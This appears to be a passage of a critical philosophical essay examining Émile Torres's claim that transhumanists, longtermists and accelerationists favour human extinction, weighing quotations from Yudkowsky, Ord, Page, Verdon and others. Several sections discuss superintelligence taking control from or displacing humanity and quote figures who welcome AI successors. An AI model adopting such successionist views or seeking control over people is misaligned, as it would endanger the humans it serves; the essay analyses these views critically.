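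Torres cites the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber alongside Sutton, but Schmidhuber's quotation is milder. He says that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" in the long run, and "that's okay". This shows that he accepts humans losing their top position, which they could survive.

### Yudkowsky's trade-off and the book with Soares

Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying, in a conversation with Faggella, that he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get god-like superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Yudkowsky added that this isn't the trade-off we face. Torres mentions this addition in April and October 2025 but leaves it out of the July essay, which lists Yudkowsky among people whose views are "overtly pro-extinctionist".

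Even with the addition, Yudkowsky is saying that he values such minds more than the survival of everyone alive, which many people would find appalling. But he is answering a question about a forced choice, and he leaves open what he would do if humans and superintelligences could both flourish. In April, Torres restated Yudkowsky's answer as a willingness to sacrifice our species if there were "some way" of creating such minds, omitting the condition that sacrificing humanity is the only way.

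Yudkowsky's remark to the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is better evidence for Torres's argument. Yudkowsky said he wasn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the organism wouldn't be better. He didn't limit this to a forced choice, and it is hard to read it as anything but acceptance. Torres infers that Yudkowsky would apparently have no problem pressing a button that caused our extinction if an AI were better than us. The remark alone doesn't show that, since someone can accept being replaced without being willing to kill everyone to bring it about.

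Torres builds on both remarks in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 review in Truthdig. In the book under review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. Torres replies that their opposition to building it is only temporary, and cites a footnote in a 2024 report from the institute. According to the footnote, never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely".

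The footnote supports Torres on this point. Someone who joined the campaign hoping for a permanent ban might reasonably feel misled by a book that omitted it. But the institute itself had published the footnote, so the view was not secret. The footnote also does not support Torres's further claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", since they would wait as long as safety required.

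Torres's larger argument in the review is that superintelligence would end our species whether or not we can control it. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill us, and a controlled one would create a posthuman utopia that has no place for us. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, and also doubts that control is possible, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison between a "perpetual safety device" and a perpetual motion machine.

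Torres relies heavily on another conversation to claim that a controlled superintelligence would also end our species. In it, Yudkowsky describes a "glorious transhumanist future" and wonders whether it would be ethical to have human children if people could have "transhuman children" instead. He compares having human children in that situation to deliberately having a disabled child, in language that Torres calls deeply offensive. He also pictures "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun, and says perhaps people would "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park.

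Torres takes the park remark to mean that humanity would be eliminated. The remark is disturbing on its own, but Yudkowsky attributes the park to people's "sentiment", presumably about the planet, and people can leave a planet without dying. Just before this, he also says he sees the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, and such a person would remain a member of Homo sapiens indefinitely.

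Yudkowsky's question about children is more troubling for anyone who wants the species to continue, because it casts doubt on whether anyone should have ordinary human children. He raises it as a moral question and leaves it open. It resembles Shiller's argument, which extends the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child with the best expected life. Together, the passages show that Yudkowsky would accept our replacement by something better and may prefer posthumans for future generations, but not that he wants to get rid of the people who already exist.

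All these conversational remarks are Yudkowsky's, but Torres attributes the same worldview to Soares. The evidence about Soares comes from the two men's joint writing and the institute's footnote. In the book, for instance, they say that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak". This leaves room for replacement by something that isn't bleak, but it is weak evidence that Soares has no concern for our species.

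### Calls for transformation

In the April 2024 Truthdig essay, Torres quotes two passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* and joins them with the word "since". Ord writes in one that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and in the other that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

Both passages are normative to some degree, since Ord thinks we would lose something by never changing. But he writes of *us* being transformed, which suggests that people would change over time rather than be replaced by a separate line of machines. The word "also" implies that he sees other ways to squander our legacy besides staying as we are. Ord doesn't say in either passage that unmodified people should disappear; Torres adds that claim. At most, the passages show that Ord would accept a future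 in which our descendants had gradually become something else.

Bostrom makes a still weaker claim in his 2013 paper on existential risk, where he suggests that permanently ruling out the transformation of human biological nature might be an existential catastrophe. This doesn't imply that everyone should become posthuman. A person can likewise object to a permanent ban on emigration without thinking that everyone should leave. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces transhumanism to rational humanism and to the idea that science could develop humans themselves. This is a project of improving people, though it could eventually produce beings that biologists would not classify as Homo sapiens. His objection to ruling out such change doesn't show that he wants our species to disappear or that he would be content if it did.

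Thiel said that the human race should survive, then called for technology that could change a person's heart, mind and whole body. But he rejected uploading, saying "I'd rather have my body". Torres concedes that Thiel doesn't appear to endorse replacing humans with autonomous AIs, but still counts his transhumanism as pro-extinctionist.

### What Page and Lanier's acquaintances reportedly believe

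Torres repeatedly quotes Larry Page as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and as saying the outcome will almost certainly be good if nobody tries to stop or enslave digital minds. The words come from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Futurism describes them as Tegmark's recollection of an argument Page made at Musk's birthday party in 2015.

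The wording is Tegmark's summary of Page's position. In the fuller version that Torres gave in 2024, the sentence continues "and that if we let digital minds be free", where "that" marks reported speech. In July 2025, Torres replaced "that" with an ellipsis, which makes the sentence read more like Page's own words. Similarly, Torres quotes Page's accusation of "speciesism" with the verb changed to the present tense in square brackets.

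Tegmark may well have summarised Page accurately. If so, Page thinks digital life is desirable and opposes attempts to restrain it. Torres adds that in Page's utopia biological life "has been marginalized and perhaps even eliminated entirely", but Tegmark doesn't say this in the passage Torres quotes. The passage makes it plausible that Page would accept our disappearance, but it is a recollection of a party conversation and so is weak evidence for anything more precise.

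The most alarming second-hand report Torres quotes comes from an interview with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says that "a lot of" the people he talks to in AI believe it would be good to wipe out humans. He also recalls a lunch in Palo Alto at which some young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because a parent becomes committed to the baby when the AI of the future is more important. Lanier strongly disapproves of these views. He doesn't name the people who hold them, so readers can't check whether he understood them correctly, or whether they meant it or were trying to shock him.

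Torres used Lanier's report in July 2025 as evidence that replacing our species with autonomous AIs had become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. Lanier later said, in the *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted by Slashdot, that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they occupy positions of great influence. The essay also calls the position niche. This supports Torres's concern about powerful individuals, but not the claim that pro-extinctionism is close to the mainstream.

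### Effective accelerationists and their denials

In December 2022, someone asked Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who leads the effective accelerationist movement, whether the movement's goal of preserving "the light of consciousness" required that consciousness to be human. He said it didn't, and that he was personally working on transferring it to inorganic matter. The following year, he said on a podcast that he didn't think humans were "the final form of living beings", and that some other form of life would travel to the stars because humans are poorly adapted to it.

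Verdon's podcast remarks are mainly descriptive and concern who goes into space, not who stays on Earth. In his 2022 answer he makes a value judgment, but only that consciousness need not be human. He could therefore accept a future without humans, but these statements don't show that he is seeking one.

Other supporters deny wanting this. The investor Garry Tan wrote that effective accelerationism "is not 'replace humans with robots'" and that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. An issue of the movement's newsletter answers "No" to the question of whether it wants to get rid of humans. Marc Andreessen, another investor, wrote that the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is". In the 2024 Truthdig essay, Torres quotes all three denials and suggests that they "might just be marketing".

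They might be insincere, but Torres's evidence is that statements by Verdon and in another issue of the newsletter seemed indifferent to humans. Those statements were also public, so they aren't private admissions that expose a public lie. A simpler explanation is that people in a loose movement disagree. Tan's statement is evidence against both charges made against him. The same is true of Andreessen's, although a general claim that machines serve us doesn't show what he would think of machines that stopped serving us.

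### Which ideologies have an advocate of replacement

Torres identifies Moravec as an early transhumanist, so transhumanism has at least one explicit advocate of replacement. Torres also mentions Shiller as an example of the transhumanists and longtermists who favour our extinction, but neither label fits Shiller neatly. Shiller rejects the transhumanist proposal to improve human beings because he expects building new minds to be easier and use fewer resources. He cares about all the generations that follow, as longtermists do, but he bases his argument on beneficence and does not present it as a defence of longtermism.

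The definitions of the other ideologies don't show that they are pro-extinctionist either. Singularitarianism is only a prediction about machine intelligence. Brennan says extropians want to *create or become* many kinds of posthuman minds. Neither would require anyone else to disappear.

| Ideology | Closest figure among those quoted | Explicit advocate of replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Moravec | Yes |
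| Extropianism | None identified as an extropian | No |
| Singularitarianism | Yudkowsky | No, though he would accept a better successor |
| Cosmism | Page, by resemblance | No, only Tegmark's summary of his view |
| Rationalism | Yudkowsky | No, though he would accept a better successor |
| Effective altruism | Ord | No, he expects transformation |
| Longtermism | Ord and Bostrom | Only if Shiller counts as a longtermist |

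Faggella, Sutton and Verdon, who most openly welcome AI successors today, fit better under accelerationism or the newer label "successionism" than under any of the seven ideologies. Their statements are good evidence that some people in the AI industry hold this view, but not evidence of what rationalists or effective altruists want.

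## Whether indifference to our species amounts to wanting it gone

Few of the people Torres quotes say that something else should replace us. Torres connects the rest of the TESCREAL movement to that position through extinction neutralism, the view that it "doesn't much matter" whether our species survives once posthumans arrive. In the newsletter passage that Naked Capitalism reproduces, Torres places the movement's views "almost without exception" between neutralism and pro-extinctionism.

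If neutralism were harmless, this wouldn't be much of an accusation. But in the June 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres argues that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. TESCREALists want posthumans to exist and expect them to run the world.
2. They don't much care whether Homo sapiens survives after that.
3. We would use resources that posthumans could put to better use, so posthumans would have good reason to get rid of us.
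4. TESCREALists are therefore promoting a future in which our species would almost certainly die out.
5. So in practice their neutralism hardly differs from pro-extinctionism.

Torres applies this argument to Ord. They admit that he never says our species should die out after the transformation he hopes for, but argue that he is pushing a worldview in which it almost certainly would.

The first four steps could be true without anyone wanting us gone. Step 4 is a prediction about what posthumans would do, whereas the label "pro-extinctionist" is a claim about what people alive today want. To support the prediction, Torres needs evidence that posthumans would have the power and motive to remove us, and that no safeguard would stop them. The label requires evidence of what people like Ord would choose if they could have posthumans either with or without Homo sapiens.

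The phrase "in practice" is partly justified. If our survival takes effort, because somebody has to set land aside for unmodified people and defend it, a pro-extinctionist would refuse to help and a neutralist wouldn't bother, so we would die out either way. But if good laws already protect us, only the pro-extinctionist has a reason to repeal them. The two views lead to the same result only if we die out when nobody acts to prevent it, so step 5 depends heavily on step 3.

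Torres's spectrum also leaves out people who want posthumans to exist and Homo sapiens to survive alongside them. Such people aren't neutral, because they would give something up to keep our species. To justify the phrase "almost without exception", Torres needs evidence that such people are rare, and some of what Torres offers is guesswork. In the 2023 Salon essay, Torres wrote that "my guess" is that virtually all TESCREALists think we will inevitably become digital, which "probably" means casting Homo sapiens aside.

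Retellings of Torres's argument can easily blur the difference between being indifferent to humanity and wanting it gone. Jacobin's introduction to Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025) first describes tech titans as "indifferent to humanity" and soon refers to their "human extinctionist preferences".

### Would posthumans get rid of us?

Torres has varied in how confidently they predict that our species would die out once posthumans arrive. In 2023 they wrote that the arrival of a posthuman species "wouldn't necessarily" mean the end of ours. In the April 2024 Truthdig essay, they thought it "more likely that we'd simply disappear" than that posthumans would keep us in pens or as pets. In June 2025 they wrote that we would "almost certainly" die out, but two months later, in the AMA journal, they wrote only that we would "likely not survive".

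The argument about resources in the June essay comes from Shiller, who was making a moral case and not a forecast. It predicts posthumans' behavior only if they try to create as much value as possible and give no special weight to existing people.

Our survival would also depend on how much posthumans would give up by leaving us Earth. In Torres's account, they spread through the universe. Earth receives roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in our galaxy. A strict maximiser would still want our share, but posthumans who cared about us even slightly could leave us the planet and lose very little. The prediction therefore depends on what posthumans would value. Many transhumanists hope to influence those values, but Torres doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence well enough to do so.

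Torres also argues that posthumans would take control for the same reason that humans dominate chimpanzees and gorillas, and that our survival would matter to them about as much as the white rhino's matters to our economy. These comparisons are better evidence that we would lose control than that we would die out. Hunters nearly wiped out the southern white rhino, and it recovered because a few people protected it while most of humanity paid no attention. Torres is right to be alarmed at the prospect of our species depending on such luck, but the comparison supports a serious risk of extinction, not near certainty.

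### Objections to the charge

Few people seem to have replied in print to the pro-extinctionist label itself. The effective accelerationists who denied wanting to replace humans did so in 2023, before Torres's main essays on the subject. Brennan's essay is about the TESCREAL label. Mantella discusses pro-extinctionism at length but shares Torres's hostility to longtermism. The best objections therefore come from the wider dispute about TESCREAL, or from ordinary moral philosophy.

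One such objection is that accepting a result you foresee is different from aiming for it. A government that builds a motorway knows that people will die on it, but it doesn't build the road to kill them. Similarly, a longtermist could expect posthumans to displace us without aiming for that.

Torres's best reply would be that a decent government also puts up crash barriers. An official who knew about the road deaths and didn't care would deserve serious blame, even without wanting anyone to die. This seems right, and it gives Torres a strong charge against anyone who expects our extinction and doesn't care. But the charge is recklessness, and it applies only to people who share Torres's prediction. If Ord thinks that unmodified humans would be fine in a posthuman world, he may be wrong about what would happen, but he isn't accepting our extinction.

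Torres's own past shows how someone can work for a posthuman future without wanting our species gone. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism*, that they were at first a critic of transhumanism, but came to think that the technologies were inevitable and that it was best to join the transhumanists and help the project go as well as possible. A person could reason like this and still hope that Homo sapiens would survive.

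Another objection is that voluntary enhancement differs from replacement. Some people might choose to become posthuman while others stayed as they were, with laws to protect them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested that "legacy humans" could persist into the posthuman era. Torres treats this suggestion as an example of neutralism, and adds that posthumans might keep these people like gorillas in a zoo.

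We can't tell from the phrase "legacy humans" whether Goertzel would mind if they died out. Sirius, who knows him and used to edit a transhumanist magazine, told Torres that Goertzel is a humanist who wants to lift everybody up and has no wish to kill off or enslave living people. Torres replied, "I recognize and affirm that", apparently about the variety of views among transhumanists in general. They explained that the term TESCREALism was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, because they thought those aspects had become the most influential. That is a reasonable way to use a critical term, but we can't then infer from it what almost everyone in the movements believes.

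Torres has a better reply to the proposal itself, which is that legacy humans would live on whatever terms the posthumans offered, and a promise of protection gives little security to people who can't enforce it. Anyone who proposes coexistence should be able to say who would guarantee it and what would happen if the posthumans changed their minds. This is a good reason not to build posthumans, but it doesn't show that the people who make the promise are insincere or want us extinct.

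Brennan objects to grouping these people together. Yudkowsky thinks we should pause AI research indefinitely, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that won't wipe us out. Andreessen thinks that those who call for delay are to blame for deaths among the sick and starving. Brennan accepts that the two men share some unusual assumptions, for instance that human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would find remarkable, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes a person's beliefs from the premises of the conversation that person has joined.

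Torres has since narrowed the term somewhat, writing in an FAQ about TESCREAL that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. Torres could also say that the charge concerns what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common. Torres says something like this about Musk and Page, whose only major disagreement, in Torres's view, is over what should replace us.

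This reply works if the charge is about ultimate values. But Torres's case against neutralists is about what their views lead to in practice, where Yudkowsky and Andreessen are pushing in opposite directions. If Torres judges Ord by the probable effects of his worldview and not by his stated wishes, then Yudkowsky's campaign to stop the technology should count heavily in Yudkowsky's favour.

Brennan points out that people who worry about advanced AI usually expect it well before 2100, so many people alive today would be among the victims of an AI disaster. AI safety researchers who prevent that disaster save those people, whatever they think about the next million years. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, because someone who expects AI to kill us within 30 years will naturally worry about AI more than about climate change.

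Torres would answer that longtermists rank these deaths well below the loss of the future. In the Canadian paper, Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who call billions of painful deaths "one very bad thing about human extinction" but "by far, not the worst thing" about it. The ranking could matter if preventing deaths conflicted with protecting the future. In the AMA journal, Torres cites Beckstead's argument that, other things being equal, we should save lives in rich countries before lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future.

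That is a disturbing conclusion, and a good reason to ask longtermists what else they would trade away. But the passage Torres quotes also says the deaths would be very bad, which someone indifferent to living people wouldn't say. Longtermists of this kind may be indifferent to whether Homo sapiens exists in a thousand years and still strongly oppose anything that would kill us now.

### Torres's own view of extinction

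Torres cannot easily dismiss that distinction, given their own ethics. In the Canadian paper they describe themselves as "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist", and so they see nothing bad in extinction that comes about because people freely choose not to have children.

The equivalence view looks a lot like neutralism, since equivalence theorists don't mind the absence of human beings in itself, whether or not anything comes after us. If indifference to our survival were in practice the same as pro-extinctionism, the equivalence view would be too. Torres rejects that conclusion, explaining in the paper that a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause suffering and death on an unimaginable scale. Torres therefore supports measures to prevent one, but a neutralist can support them for the same reason.

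Torres could reply that neutralists are also helping to create posthumans, and that this puts us in danger. That would justify calling neutralists a danger to us, but the riskiness of what they are doing isn't evidence that they want our species gone.

A hostile reader could also build a case against Torres from short quotations. In the same paper, Torres says they are "somewhat sympathetic" with all three arguments they discuss for pro-extinctionism: that life is inherently not worth living, that the world happens to contain a terrible amount of suffering, and that we are destroying the rest of nature. Torres illustrates the second with pages of statistics, including 25,000 deaths a day from hunger and related illnesses. Torres also believes that suffering counts for more than happiness and identifies as an empirical pessimist, meaning someone who thinks that things are in fact very bad.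 The Observer used "pro-extinctionist" in the headline of a profile of Torres.

It is wrong to call Torres a pro-extinctionist. Torres writes "I am not a pro-extinctionist" in the same sentence that mentions their sympathy for the view, and people can find an argument appealing without accepting its conclusion. They can also think that a peaceful end to humanity would not be a tragedy without hoping it happens. Torres deserves to have readers make these distinctions, and so do the transhumanists and longtermists Torres writes about.

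### What would be wrong with a painless succession?

Suppose good arguments convince everyone, without pressure, to raise artificial children instead of human ones, much as Shiller proposes. Torres discusses a similar case in the Canadian paper, in which a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong and our species dies out over 120 years, leaving no successors. Equivalence theorists would presumably accept both.

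Torres could say that the process would probably do more harm than this description suggests. The last generations might feel lonely and hopeless, because much of what people do makes sense to them only if others will come after them. Torres calls the idea that extinction could cause this extra suffering the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". The worry is serious if the world would be left empty, but probably less serious if people thought of the machines as their children, though some surely wouldn't.

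A succession through mind uploading could be far more harmful. In the July 2025 essay, Torres argues that an upload would not be the person who was uploaded, because two copies of the same mind could run at once, one in France and one in China, and a person can't be in two places at the same time. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who says that anyone who uploaded themselves would be committing "a very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. If he is right and everyone chose to upload, they would all kill themselves by mistake. An equivalence theorist can condemn that without valuing the species. But the argument doesn't apply to a succession in which people simply have no human children.

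Torres has a stronger argument about coercion. In 2024, Torres noted that the accelerationist view, unlike most older forms of pro-extinctionism, is compatible with machines taking over against our will. A footnote in the Canadian paper, on a different point, puts the smallest population that could sustain our species at between 150 and 40,000 people. Even the higher figure is about one in 200,000 people alive today. If that many people wanted to keep having human children, and were free to do so, Homo sapiens could survive indefinitely. So if our species did disappear after posthumans took over, it would be reasonable to suspect that somebody had overruled the people who wanted to continue.

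This is probably the best objection to succession that Torres can make as an equivalence theorist. It counts against anyone who would force the change on others or build machines that might, but not against a transhumanist who would accept our disappearance only if everyone had agreed to it.

Torres's objection to succession also applies only for a limited time. In the 2024 Truthdig essay, Torres defines the real humanists, themselves included, as people who oppose posthumans "replacing or marginalizing our species within the next few centuries or millennia". These humanists accept that our species will disappear in the very long run. In the later call for abstracts, Torres similarly asks for moral reasons to preserve our species "at least within the foreseeable future".

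For an equivalence theorist, timing can matter only because of its effects on people. A replacement within decades would affect people who are already alive and have made plans, and would leave little time to get anyone's consent. A change spread over thousands of years might harm nobody. But the voluntary succession described above would take only about 120 years, and Torres would have to oppose it as a humanist while finding nothing bad in it as an equivalence theorist.

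The qualifications in Torres's position may resolve this. Torres is also sympathetic to a further-loss view they call "humanism", and says their position draws on all three families of views. If the existence of our species has some value of its own, then even a painless and unanimous succession would involve a loss, and Torres has a reason to oppose it that doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. Finneron-Burns's idea that we feel kinship with our own kind could help explain where that value comes from. But the same value would be lost if everyone freely chose to have no children and nothing came after us, so Torres would have to say that this, too, was bad in one respect, even if nobody had done anything wrong.
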